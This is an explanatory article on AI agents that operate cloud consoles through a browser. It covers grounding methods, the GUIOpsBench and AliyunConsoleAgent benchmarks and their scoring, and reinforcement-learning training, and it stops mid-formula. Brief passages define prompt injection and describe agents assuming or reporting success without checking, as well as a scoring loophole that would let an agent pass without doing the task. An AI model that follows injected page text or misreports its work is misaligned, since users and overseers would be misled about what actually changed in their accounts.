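# AI agents that operate cloud consoles through the browser: reliability, errors and security

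## How an AI agent operates a cloud console

A cloud console is the website where a cloud provider's customers manage the servers, networks and databases they rent, and the permissions of the people and programs that use them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud each have one. An engineer signs in through a browser, then fills in forms and clicks buttons to create, change or delete resources. A computer-use agent can do the same work in the same browser. The agent runs an AI model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the screen or the page and outputs instructions to click, type or scroll, which conventional software carries out.

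### What lies behind the buttons

Engineers have three common alternatives to the console: typing commands, calling the provider's software libraries from a program, and writing infrastructure code, a file that describes the servers and networks a tool such as Terraform should create. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, point out that the console and its alternatives all turn a customer's actions into calls to the provider's APIs (application programming interfaces, the fixed set of requests that its servers accept from other software). They compare these APIs to the system calls of an operating system.

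Someone filling in the form for a new virtual server on Google Cloud can press "Equivalent code" to see the API request and the command that would create the same server. On Azure, according to Microsoft, a service named Resource Manager receives requests from every tool and checks the sender's identity and permissions before forwarding them, so a click in the console goes through the same permission check as a command.

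*GUIOpsBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for console agents, examined two months of operations tickets from one large cloud provider and found that staff had completed 89% of them entirely in graphical interfaces. The paper attributes this partly to confirmation dialogs and previews, which let a person watch a change and stop it, and partly to engineers checking their work on visual dashboards. It also argues that many console functions have no programmatic counterpart. This is its weakest argument, because its example is a public list of gaps in CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-code tool, and a feature missing there may still have an API. Microsoft says everything in the Azure portal is also available by command line and API, though Yang and colleagues found a service-health dashboard that only the portal offered.

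### One turn of the loop

Google's developer documentation describes the loop in four steps. The application sends the model the task and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a short statement of intent. The application performs the click, then takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the application reaches its turn limit.

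The coordinates in this example refer to a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. For a browser window of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the application converts them to pixel (648, 108) and has Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, click there. Google's sample code then allows up to five seconds for the page to load and waits one more second before taking the next screenshot.

The model acts on the browser only through the application, where a developer can log an action, refuse it, or ask a person to approve it. The model may return several actions at once, and one such batch can complete a multi-step change within a single turn. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, therefore advises checking before each action in a batch. The guide also warns that the model sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result. It suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after every step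 and state whether the step worked.

### Three ways to show the page

To click, the agent must turn an intention ("click Edit on the third row") into a specific element or screen position. Researchers call this grounding, and its difficulty depends a good deal on the format in which the model receives the page.

The most direct way to show the console to the model is a screenshot, to which the model replies with coordinates. A screenshot preserves colour, layout and charts but loses fine detail, because applications usually have to shrink it first. Anthropic's sample code reduces an image until its longer side is at most 1,568 pixels and its area at most 1.15 million pixels. This shrinks a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 to about 37% of its width, and an icon 16 pixels wide to about six. The model can ask to zoom in on a region at full resolution, but this takes another action. A screenshot also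 omits everything below the visible part of the page, and coordinates chosen from it go wrong if the layout shifts before the click.

Alternatively, the application can send text. Every browser keeps a structured description of the page, the DOM (document object model), which lists the page's elements and their text. From it the browser derives an accessibility tree, a simpler version meant for screen readers. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a line of this tree might read: button "Search" [ref_4]. The model answers with the reference, and the application clicks exactly that button wherever it happens to be on the screen. This removes the problem of aim. The losses are of another kind:

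- Charts and other graphics that a page paints as pixels often have no useful entry in the tree. Nor do long lists that load only their visible rows, or panels embedded from another site.
- Large pages produce long trees. Anthropic tells developers to cut the output at 50,000 characters, after which the model has to read the page piece by piece.
- References expire. Playwright's *Snapshots* gives their lifetime as "valid until the page changes", and a click on an old reference returns an error, so the agent must read the page again. A console table that refreshes itself could cause this often.

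In the set-of-marks method, the application finds the clickable elements through the browser and draws a numbered label over each one in the screenshot. The model replies with a number, so it sees the charts and colours but doesn't have to estimate coordinates. Rong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AliyunConsoleAgent*, chose this method for Alibaba Cloud's console after internal tests in which models picked numbers noticeably more accurately than they predicted coordinates.

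The weak point of set-of-marks is the code that finds the elements. If it misses a control, the control gets no number, and the agent has no normal way to click it. Rong and colleagues had trouble with non-standard date pickers and file uploaders. They also describe the code as fragile because the provider keeps changing the front end. They expect to switch to plain screenshots once models can click accurately enough.

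### A small task from start to finish

Huang and colleagues describe a routine job that an engineer did by hand. The engineer received a ticket to bring a new order-query service online, which meant creating a server and placing it behind a load balancer. A load balancer spreads incoming requests over several servers and normally sends traffic only to those that pass regular health checks.

The engineer first opened the form for a new server and chose the network that the service's other servers already used, a security group (a set of firewall rules) and a billing mode. Each choice depended on reading something on the page, such as which network segment already carried the service's traffic. The engineer then added the new server to the load balancer's group. The console had accepted every form, but the monitoring page showed the server in red, as unhealthy, and a heatmap of connections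 showed no traffic reaching it. The security group did not allow traffic on the port that the health check used. The engineer opened the port, watched the indicator turn green and the heatmap fill in, and closed the ticket. The work took about 15 minutes and five console pages.

An agent would go through the same pages over several turns of the loop. Filling in the forms is mostly grounding, and the harder part comes afterwards. An agent that stopped after adding the server to the group would report success even though the server was serving no users. To avoid this, it has to open the monitoring page without an error message to prompt it, read a coloured indicator and a heatmap, and connect them with a firewall rule on a different page. After the fix it has to wait, because the indicator changes only when a later health check succeeds.

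### Hidden state

The closed port belongs to what Rong and colleagues call hidden backend state. They model the console as a partially observable decision process. The true state includes the visible page and also the configuration behind it, such as networks and permissions, while at step *t* the agent receives only an observation

z_t = (I_t, E_t, H_t),

where I_t is the marked screenshot, E_t the text extracted from the DOM and H_t the history of its own actions. Two accounts can show the same page and respond differently to the same click. Huang and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the state is just the screenshot and the DOM. That is convenient for building a dataset, but their own load-balancer story fits the wider definition better.

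Permissions are one part of this state. A button may be greyed out, or the provider may refuse the request after the agent presses it, with little on the page to explain why. Quotas are another part. The provider caps how many resources of a type an account may have, and a correctly completed form fails once the account reaches the cap. Dependencies are a third. Some servers must be active before the customer can cancel them, and switching an Azure server from standard to "spot" pricing (cheaper capacity that the provider can take back) requires saving a copy of the server, destroying it and building a new one from the copy.

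Timing also causes problems. A console may accept a request immediately but take minutes to complete it, and Rong and colleagues encountered tasks that needed a backup the system made only once every 24 hours. If someone else is changing the same resource at the same time, Azure accepts one update and rejects the other with an error code. A program receives that code directly, but a browser agent sees whatever message the page displays, and Yang and colleagues found such messages harder to interpret.

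### Why consoles are harder than ordinary websites

Cloud consoles usually have more controls than shopping and travel sites, though those sites also have delays and hidden rules. According to Rong and colleagues, a console page typically contains hundreds of small interactive elements, many of which look identical. Huang and colleagues give the example of a table with ten "Edit" icons in one column, each 16 by 16 pixels. Models working from screenshots often missed such targets by a few pixels and hit blank space or the neighbouring cell. Clicking blank space wastes a turn, while clicking a neighbouring Edit icon opens the settings of a different resource, in a form that looks just like the right one. Working from text does not entirely remove the ambiguity, because ten buttons with the same name give ten nearly identical entries, and the model has to work out which row each belongs to.

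Consoles also present much of their information in graphics, including time series, heatmaps and diagrams of how resources connect. A single job usually involves several linked resources. The load-balancer task involved a server, a network, a firewall and the balancer, each with its own page. A mistake on one page showed up only on another.

### Sign-in, permissions and records

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives the browser, which sends it back with each later request. A session is the browser state, including cookies, that makes a website treat each request as coming from the signed-in user. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, a person signs in and then hands the browser over to the agent, which works inside that person's session and never needs the password. Playwright's tool for AI agents keeps cookies and login state from one session to the next by default.

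A role is the set of permissions under which a person or program acts in a cloud account. The provider's audit log records which identity made each change and when. AWS's log, CloudTrail, covers actions from the console, the command line and the APIs, and customers can search the past 90 days of management events for free.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text it reads, such as text on a web page, as an instruction. Anthropic warns that its model sometimes follows such text even when it conflicts with the user's request.

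### How researchers judge success

An agent's report that it has finished a task is unreliable, so researchers check in other ways. One is to inspect the final state of the account, for example to see whether the server exists, is in the right network and is behind the right load balancer. Huang and colleagues count a task as a success if the resources pass such a check.

Rong and colleagues check each test task against the audit log, using an expert-approved rule that looks for particular API requests with particular parameters. The rule covers the period from the start of the run until shortly after its end, to allow for changes that finish late. An agent passes only if the provider recorded the change, so reaching a page that looks right is not enough. But some tasks leave no distinctive event in the log. Both methods also test only what someone thought to specify. A run that attached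 the right server but deleted the wrong one could pass unless the check also covered deletions.

When a task has no clear event to check, a second AI model can read the record of the run and judge whether it succeeded. Huang and colleagues saw such judges treat a payment confirmation page as a failure and accept unfinished tasks because the expected keywords appeared on a landing page. When training their agent, Rong and colleagues used two judging models and discarded any run on which the judges disagreed. On 308 runs labelled by experts, the pair was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a single judge.

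When each task is run three times, pass@1 is the mean success rate of single runs, and pass@3 is the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of the three. The gap between them depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If an agent always succeeds at six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four, both measures are 60%. If it instead has a 60% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, independently of earlier attempts, pass@1 is still 60% but pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Pass@3 is meaningful when someone can detect a failure and safely try again, as when an agent is checking documentation in a test account, but on a production system the failed attempt may already have changed something.

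For long tasks, researchers often divide the work into checkpoints. The strict score is the share of tasks completed in full, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints met per task. Suppose the load-balancer job had five checkpoints (server created, correct network, server attached, port open, health check green). An agent that forgot to open the port would also fail the health check, so it would score 60% on the partial measure and zero on the strict one. The new server would receive no traffic.

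## A benchmark on four live cloud consoles

GUIOpsBench, which Huang and colleagues published in November 2026, measures how well AI models operate the live consoles of AWS, Google Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcengine. Volcengine is the cloud business of ByteDance, where several of the authors work. The best of seven models completed 13.7% of the tasks using only screenshots. The best result was 50.1% when models had numbered labels drawn from the DOM and several agents worked together. Mishandled coordinates may partly explain the 13.7% figure, and the 50.1% figure comes partly from tasks that the same agent system helped select.

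### Two ways of collecting data

The benchmark has 21,680 samples in three families. The largest family, with 15,284 samples, consists of questions about a screenshot, such as which button to press to top up an account. Another 5,033 samples pair a screenshot with an instruction and the element the instruction refers to. The remaining 1,363 are whole tasks, which take about ten steps on average.

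For some of the tasks, the researchers collected 624 procedures from the four providers' help pages and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each as a goal, a list of prerequisites, a sequence of steps and a final check. Help pages often leave details open, so the model filled them in, for example by changing "Enter a name" to "Enter eni-01". The researchers also ordered the procedures by dependency, so that the one creating a disk snapshot ran before the one that needed it.

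TrajMAS, a system of four agents, then carried out the procedures on the live consoles. All four agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at this stage. A controller keeps track of the task. A reasoner looks at the screenshot with its numbered labels and picks the next action, an executor performs it, and an evaluator compares the page before and after to decide whether the step is complete. Each run is limited to 20 steps. Dangerous actions such as deleting an account required a second authentication, so the agents could reach the final dialog without doing any damage.

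A judging model sorted the runs into definite passes, ambiguous cases and definite failures, and six senior engineers reviewed all but the definite passes. After the review, 53% of the runs passed. The failed runs supplied material for the questions and the click samples.

Documentation covers only part of a console, so Huang and colleagues also let a program explore without any goal. It gave each possible action *a* on page *s* a priority of

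H(a, s) = λ_freq / √(N + 1) + λ_nav · 1[a is in the sidebar],

where N is the number of earlier visits to the page the action leads to, the two λs are weights, and the last factor is 1 for sidebar links and 0 otherwise. An untried link receives the full first term, while a link to a page with eight earlier visits receives a third of it. The program mostly favoured high-priority actions but gave 15% of the weight to a uniformly random choice, which kept it from going round in circles. It reached 7,330 page states that the documented procedures never touched, including billing dashboards and quota pages.

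An AI model then examined the screenshots before and after each click and wrote an instruction that would explain the click. It merged consecutive clicks into a single task when one purpose could plausibly explain them all. The engineers discarded incoherent and trivial tasks and kept 739, or 68%.

### What the seven models achieved

The researchers scored answers to the questions by comparing their keywords with a reference list and computing an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's keywords that are right with the share of the expected keywords that it names. The models averaged 0.682 on navigation questions but 0.451 on questions about specific operations. ByteDance's Seed-1.6 fell furthest, from 0.731 to 0.196. The keyword score also penalises long answers. GPT-5.2 came closest to the reference answers in meaning but ranked only fifth on keywords because it listed too many.

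These questions are probably easier than a random sample. The researchers kept a question generated from exploration only if GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 all gave matching keywords. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes many questions that these models would have gotten wrong, and Gemini 3 Flash is one of the seven models tested.

For whole tasks, each agent received the goal and the written procedure, so it did not have to work out what to do. It had to return pixel coordinates in the screenshot setting, while in the TrajMAS setting it chose among numbered labels and worked within the team of agents. The table gives percentages, and the task figures are unweighted averages over the four providers.

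| Model | Clicks on target | Tasks, screenshots only | Tasks, TrajMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.09 | 13.7 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.07 | 2.4 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.27 | 7.3 | 46.9 |
| Seed-1.6 | 1.60 | 5.3 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.69 | 6.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 2.13 | 3.7 | 26.9 |
| InternVL (7B) | 1.19 | 3.7 | 25.0 |

In the TrajMAS setting, the top three models finished within about three points of each other, although GPT-5.2 had hit nearly 18 times as many click targets as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude reasons well about consoles but cannot click accurately, and that labels removed that problem.

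That may be right, but TrajMAS both replaces coordinates with labels and adds an evaluator that checks every step. An agent that notices a failed step can retry it, whether it clicks by label or by coordinates. The paper doesn't test labels with a single agent or coordinates with several agents, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. It is also unclear whether all four roles switched to the model under test or some stayed with GPT-5.2.

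### Near misses on dense pages

A click counts as correct only if its coordinates fall inside the rectangle around the target element. Suppose an Edit icon 16 pixels square runs from x = 800 to 816 and y = 400 to 416. A click at (808, 408) is correct, but a click at (819, 408), three pixels beyond the right edge, is incorrect and gets no partial credit for being close.

The near misses in columns of identical Edit icons therefore all count as failures, as they would in a browser. Huang and colleagues attribute them to compressing large screenshots into a limited number of tokens, the units in which a model processes its input.

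Newer models still have trouble with icons. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested clicks in 100 professional applications and found that icons made up 38% of the targets but 57.3% of the failures.

The scoring of clicks can count a valid choice as a miss. For samples from the exploration, the program clicked an element and a model guessed the instruction afterwards. The scorer accepts only that element, even if another control on the page would do the same job. Experts reviewed a fifth of the question-and-answer pairs, with 96% agreement, but the researchers report no such figure for the click instructions.

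### Coordinate formats and image scaling

An accuracy near 1% raises doubts about the measurement. Models return coordinates in different systems. Gemini 3 Flash uses the 1,000-by-1,000 grid described earlier, according to *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark for media-editing software. Huang and colleagues compare predictions with targets in pixels and do not mention converting between coordinate systems.

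Sacco and colleagues measured how much a missing coordinate conversion can lower scores. They told every model to answer in pixels, but Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max mostly used the 1,000-point grid. Without conversion, Gemini scored 3.1% and Qwen 2.8%. When the researchers converted the same answers to pixels, the scores rose to 78.1% and 55.4%. The unconverted scores are similar to the 4.27% and 2.13% that earlier models from the same two families scored on GUIOpsBench.

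Claude has a different version of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an image above the size limit shrinks before the model sees it, and the model's coordinates refer to the smaller image. A 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot becomes 1,456 by 819, so a perfectly accurate model would place a button at (1500, 600) at about (1138, 455). Software that didn't rescale these coordinates would click 362 pixels too far left and 145 too high. On the 1,000-point grid, the same button is at about (781, 556), so the unconverted click would be 719 pixels too far left. With either error, clicks would hit only targets near the top left corner, where the displacement is small. Consoles often keep a menu there, which could explain occasional hits.

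Rescaling is routinely necessary. In *GUI-Primitives*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) had to rescale 1,297 of 1,581 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of clicks in professional software. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), unscaled screenshots are the most common cause of poor click accuracy.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) describes ScreenSpot-Pro as a benchmark with screenshots of up to 5,120 by 2,880 pixels that also counts a click only if it lands inside the target's rectangle. Because both benchmarks use this strict scoring rule, it can't explain the difference between them.

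- Qwen3-VL, in the 235B size that GUIOpsBench tested, hit 59.5% of targets in the category for computer-aided design, according to *Chain-of-Ground* (2025). On consoles it hit 2.13%.
- Seed1.5-VL, the predecessor of Seed-1.6, scored 60.9% in *GUI-Spotlight* (2025). Seed-1.6 scored 1.60% on consoles.
- GPT-5.2 scored 86.3% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), with a Python tool, which a model can use to crop and enlarge an image. OpenAI adds that scores without the tool are "much lower". On consoles GPT-5.2 scored 19.09%.
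- GPT-4o scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro in *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), far below all of these. On consoles it came second, with 7.69%.

The difficulty of consoles doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o, one of the weakest models at clicking, ranked ahead of much stronger ones. Dense pages should lower every model's score, and it isn't obvious why they would change the order in this way. A conversion error that affected some models more than others would explain the reversal.

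But very low scores can also occur without a format error. Jahin and Parvez converted the coordinates, and every model they tested still scored close to zero on real desktop screenshots. Their instructions are harder, though, because they identify the target by its position relative to another element. High resolution also causes difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, argue that accuracy falls because models must infer how image patches map to pixel positions, and that this inference breaks down at screen sizes absent from their training.

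The pattern of the misses would settle the matter. According to Anthropic, clicks that are consistently off in one direction suggest mismatched dimensions, while clicks that land in roughly the right area suggest that the target is too small or that detail was lost when the image was shrunk. Huang and colleagues describe misses of a few pixels, which fits the second pattern. But they don't report the distribution of distances or break the misses down by model, so the description could easily hold for GPT-5.2 and not for Claude.

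GPT-5.2's 19% is a plausible measure of how well it clicks in dense pages without extra tools. The scores of Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Seed probably reflect the set-up at least partly. If so, the same fault would also have lowered their task scores in the screenshot setting, and Claude's score would have risen from 2.4% to 48.9% partly because labels avoided a conversion error. Labels can also help in their own right. Jahin and Parvez raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 87% by marking elements, but they marked only the right element and one alternative, whereas a console page may have hundreds of elements.

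### Which tasks entered the test

According to Huang and colleagues, successful TrajMAS runs became test tasks and failed runs went into the other two families. This would make the test easier for TrajMAS, and for GPT-5.2 in particular, because it would exclude any procedure they had failed to complete. The exploration program had no such bias, since it chose its clicks by formula.

The numbers do not quite fit this account. If each procedure had been run once and 53% of the runs had passed, there would be about 331 tasks from documentation, but the dataset has 624, the same as the number of procedures. Perhaps the researchers repeated failed procedures until each had a passing run, which would take about 1,180 runs at that rate. In that case, GPT-5.2 inside TrajMAS had already completed each of these tasks at least once before the test began. Or the 624 may include failed runs. The tasks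 would then be less strongly selected for ones GPT-5.2 could complete, but nearly half of the reference runs from documentation would show an agent getting the task wrong. The paper's description fits the first explanation better, although it does not mention repeated runs.

The other 739 tasks, more than half the total, include opening the dashboard for private networks and checking the security group settings. This changes nothing in the account, yet the success measure supposedly checks the final state of the cloud resources, and the paper does not explain how it verifies such tasks. It also does not give separate success rates for documented and explored tasks, although an agent that can find a page but cannot configure a server might do well on one group and badly on the other.

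### Success with few matching steps

The researchers checked the final result and also compared each agent's steps with the reference run. A step matches only if it has the same type of action and the same target element. On Alibaba Cloud, GPT-5.2 working from screenshots completed 13.8% of tasks, with an F1 score of 14.1 for its steps. With TrajMAS, it completed 67.9%, but its step F1 score fell to 12.7.

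Extra steps explain only part of this. *MMBench-GUI* (2025), which tested agents on several operating systems, found many redundant steps even in tasks that the agents completed. Such steps lower precision, the share of the agent's steps that appear in the reference. But recall, the share of the reference steps that the agent performed, was also low. GPT-5.2 succeeded while performing only 12.6% of the reference steps.

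A harmless explanation is that consoles offer several routes to the same result. An engineer can open the list of servers from the side menu, the search box or a shortcut on the home page, and each route uses different page elements. For the explored tasks, the reference path is reconstructed from undirected exploration, so a sensible agent has no reason to follow it. If this is the full explanation, the step score is a poor measure of the quality of the work and readers can ignore it.

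More seriously, the agent may not have caused some of the successes. TrajMAS returned the browser to the console's home page after each procedure, but Huang and colleagues do not mention restoring the account. If the network interface "eni-01" from the collection run still existed, a check for it would pass before the agent did anything. InternVL's results on Volcengine add to this suspicion, because it hit 0.00% of the click targets there but still completed 6.3% of the tasks from screenshots alone. Tasks that need very little clicking could also explain this. Testing an agent that does nothing would have distinguished between the two explanations.

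### Differences between providers

With TrajMAS, success depended heavily on the provider. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and the last row is the unweighted average of the seven models.

| Model | Alibaba Cloud | AWS | Google Cloud | Volcengine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 26.3 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8 | 34.4 | 37.0 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 53.3 |
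| Seed-1.6 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 27.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 41.9 | 21.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 13.3 | 21.7 | 18.9 | 53.7 |
| InternVL | 7.8 | 31.8 | 11.8 | 48.5 |
| Average | 31.6 | 37.0 | 24.9 | 53.7 |

GPT-5.2 did best on Alibaba Cloud, Gemini on AWS, and Claude on the other two consoles. Scores varied most on Alibaba Cloud, from 7.8% to 67.9%. Rong and colleagues built a specialised agent for that console.

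Huang and colleagues suggest that Volcengine's interface is simpler and more consistent, and that Google Cloud's pages may be harder because they load content dynamically. They tested neither idea. Inaccurate clicking is unlikely to explain the difference between providers, since TrajMAS agents choose labels, and GPT-5.2 scored between 18% and 22% on every provider in the separate click test. Having to wait for pages to finish loading is a plausible reason the agents struggled on Google Cloud.

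Models did not consistently do better on their own company's cloud. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had its worst result on Alibaba Cloud, and Google's Gemini had its worst on Google Cloud. ByteDance's Seed-1.6 scored 63.6% on Volcengine, which ByteDance also owns, but Claude did better there.

The larger problem is that each provider has its own tasks, drawn from its own documentation and pages. A provider whose help pages describe short, simple jobs will look easy even if its console is hard to use. To compare the consoles, researchers would need to test the same job on all four, such as creating a server in a given network and opening one port. The paper also reports no error bars or repeated runs, so smaller differences, such as the five points between AWS and Alibaba Cloud, may be due to chance.

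### The models left out

Huang and colleagues left out top-tier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus because these were too expensive and took more than 35 seconds per step. The cost may well be prohibitive, but the delay is a weaker reason. At 35 seconds per step, a ten-step task takes about six minutes, while the engineer in the load-balancer story needed 15 minutes for one ticket.

The choice of models also makes the table a poor way to rank companies. The paper describes its proprietary models as mid-tier, but OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 as its most capable series yet, with only a Pro version above it. Anthropic and Google each had a stronger model that the benchmark did not test.

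All seven models are now old. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and a comparison table from Google DeepMind lists the newer Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Models have also become better at clicking. Claude Fable 5 hit 82.4% of the targets in professional applications when Sacco and colleagues tested it. Their screenshots measured only 1,024 by 768 pixels, so the result does not apply directly to a console on a large screen.

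## Alibaba Cloud's tests and deployment of a console agent

Rong and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud built AliyunConsoleAgent, which checks the company's help pages by carrying out each documented procedure in the real console. They put much of their engineering into the state of each account before a run, a detail that GUIOpsBench left unclear. In results from June 2026, the best general-purpose model completed 65.34% of 278 mostly difficult tasks in a single run. A smaller model that the team trained for the console completed 63.52% at about a twelfth of the cost.

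The agent is meant to catch documentation drift, the growing mismatch between written procedures and the console they describe. The team estimates that keeping every page current would take 4 million inspections a year. Staff take about 1.6 hours per inspection and cover less than 1% of the total.

### When a missing server looks like a mistake

The steps in a help page on cancelling a subscription server work only if the account has such a server. In an empty account, an agent that follows them reaches an empty list and cannot continue, and the record of its run looks much like that of an agent that opened the wrong page. A leftover server with the wrong settings can also lead the agent into the wrong form, and two runs in one account can change the same resource at the same time.

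Rong and colleagues describe two simple ways of assigning accounts to tasks, neither of which worked well. Giving each task its own empty account allows many runs in parallel, but most tasks fail before the agent can do anything useful. Running tasks one after another in a shared account lets later tasks use what earlier ones left behind, but a full audit took about five days.

Their own system keeps the separate accounts and fills each one before the run starts. For each help page it stores a record

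M = ⟨D, K, C_create, C_verify, C_destroy⟩,

where D describes the required resources in words, K lists their exact attributes, and the three C terms are programs that create, check and delete them. For the page on cancelling a server, K specifies prepaid billing, a server type, an operating system image, a zone in Beijing and a disk type. The billing entry is essential, because a pay-as-you-go server has no subscription to cancel.

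An AI coding agent called ResourceCoder writes these records in advance. It works out which resources each page requires, including any the page only implies, and writes Terraform code to create them. It then runs the code in a sandbox and corrects errors until it works. For example, it replaces server types the company has discontinued and switches to another zone when a quota runs out. The code builds its own networks and firewalls under random names, so it does not depend on anything already in the account. The team has working records for more than 4,000 pages.

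Some missing resources become apparent only during a run. The console agent can then pause and request the resource it needs, and ResourceCoder creates it with code and reports what it made. After the run, the system deletes everything in dependency order and reuses the account.

On ECS, the company's virtual-server product, provisioning raised the success rate from 33.81% with empty accounts to 84.39%. It also cut the time for a full audit to about an hour, given enough accounts and machines. Across ten products, the success rate with provisioning averaged 80%, four percentage points higher than with the shared account.

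The 50-point gain was measured on one product, ECS, against a set of accounts in which most tasks could not be completed. Compared with the shared account, provisioning mainly increased speed, with a small gain in accuracy. Still, the ECS figures show that the contents of an account can change a score by more than the choice of model usually does, so a low success rate on a console benchmark may be a poor measure of the agent's ability.

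### Scoring from the audit log

The test covers 12 products. Of its 278 tasks, 76 match the mix of everyday production work, and 202 come from procedures that often fail in production. The team kept the test pages out of the training data, but because the split is by page, the trained model may have practised on other pages about the same product, with many of the same forms.

A run passes only if the audit log contains the request specified in the task's rule. According to Alibaba Cloud's *ActionTrail* documentation, log entries also show whether a request succeeded. Entries typically arrive within 10 minutes, so a scorer has to wait before concluding that the agent didn't make the request.

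Tests on desktop software support this choice of method. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 120 runs. Programs that inspected the software's state agreed with people on 113 runs, while an AI judge agreed on 95. Serious mistakes often look small on the screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. The programs needed debugging, though. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements to faults in the checks. Rong and colleagues report no error rate for their own rules.

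A log-based test can include only tasks that leave a recognisable log entry. By default, Alibaba Cloud logs management operations, such as creating a server, but not reads and writes of the data inside a resource, so a file upload to storage would not be logged without extra set-up. The test therefore requires real changes to the account, whereas many GUIOpsBench tasks only required opening a page. It does not score whether the agent inspects the result afterwards, which was the harder part of the load-balancer job.

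The provisioning system also creates a possible loophole. If the task is to create a network and the agent asks ResourceCoder for one during the run, the log would contain a successful creation request even though the agent never filled in the form. The log distinguishes console actions from API calls, so a rule could exclude this case, but the paper does not say whether the rules do.

### Results and costs

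Each model attempted every task three times, using numbered labels and the same provisioning. In the table, ± is the standard deviation across the three runs. Seven yuan is about one US dollar. The three rows marked 32B show Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL model, which has 32 billion parameters, at different stages of training.

| Model | Yuan per task | pass@1 (%) | pass@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7.00 | 65.34 ± 2.15 | 79.86 |
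| 32B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.56 | 63.52 ± 1.86 | 75.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.50 | 62.08 ± 2.00 | 76.09 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.70 | 60.79 ± 0.72 | 73.38 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.97 | 57.69 ± 1.50 | 72.66 |
| 32B, imitation only | 0.56 | 56.89 ± 0.83 | 72.66 |
| 32B, untrained for the console | 0.56 | 43.28 ± 0.50 | 60.79 |

Rong and colleagues conclude that the trained model can replace the proprietary ones. It trails Gemini by 1.82 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.27 to 7.39. The interval includes both zero and a seven-point lead for Gemini, so the test establishes neither that Gemini is better nor that the two are equal. The interval's midpoint is about 3.1, although resampling an average over 278 tasks would normally give an interval centred near the measured gap. Rong and colleagues do not explain the difference.

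Gemini's lead over the trained model is wider under pass@3, which counts a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Gemini completed 222 tasks by this measure, and the trained model completed 209. Gemini scored 88.16% on the everyday tasks and 76.73% on the hard ones, compared with 84.21% and 71.78% for the trained model.

GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much as Gemini and did slightly worse. Its pass@3 score matches 210 tasks out of 276 but no whole number out of 278, so two tasks are probably missing from its results, too few to affect the ranking. As with GUIOpsBench, newer models have come out since, so the best score in the table is probably no longer the best available.

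The trained model's cost of 0.56 yuan is based on running it on four of the company's own graphics processors at 0.4 requests per second. The cost column covers only running the models, not the servers and databases that each test must rent, which the team describes as a substantial expense.

### Learning from successful runs

The first training stage was imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The team collected runs by stronger models and kept those that completed the task or found a real error in the help page. An AI model then removed useless actions and detours from these runs. The 32B model also explored the console, proposing and carrying out its own tasks to create, read, update or delete resources. Its successful runs, cleaned in the same way, extended the training data to pages that the help documents do not cover.

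This produced about 160,000 single steps. At each one, the model learned to write a short assessment of its progress and then the next action. Pass@1 rose 13.61 points, from 43.28% to 56.89%. The paper gives no confidence interval for this gain, but the gain is many times larger than the variation between runs.

On a separate test of 400 single steps, imitation learning raised the model's accuracy from 83.00% to 92.75%, close to Gemini's 95.25%. The model still had trouble when a page stated only a general aim or left out a prerequisite. In those cases it defaulted to simple choices, such as the first item in a list.

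### Learning from its own attempts

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks in live accounts and training made the actions in successful runs more likely. The method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model makes a group of 16 attempts at a task.
2. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the task has a clear log event, the audit log decides. For other tasks, the two judging models must agree.
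3. The system compares each reward r with the others for that task by computing (r − μ) / σ, where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
4. A further normalisation across all tasks in the batch puts these values on a common scale. The result is called the advantage, A.
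5. The model's parameters change so as to reduce the loss

   −min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A) + 0.1·½(log π − log π_ref)².

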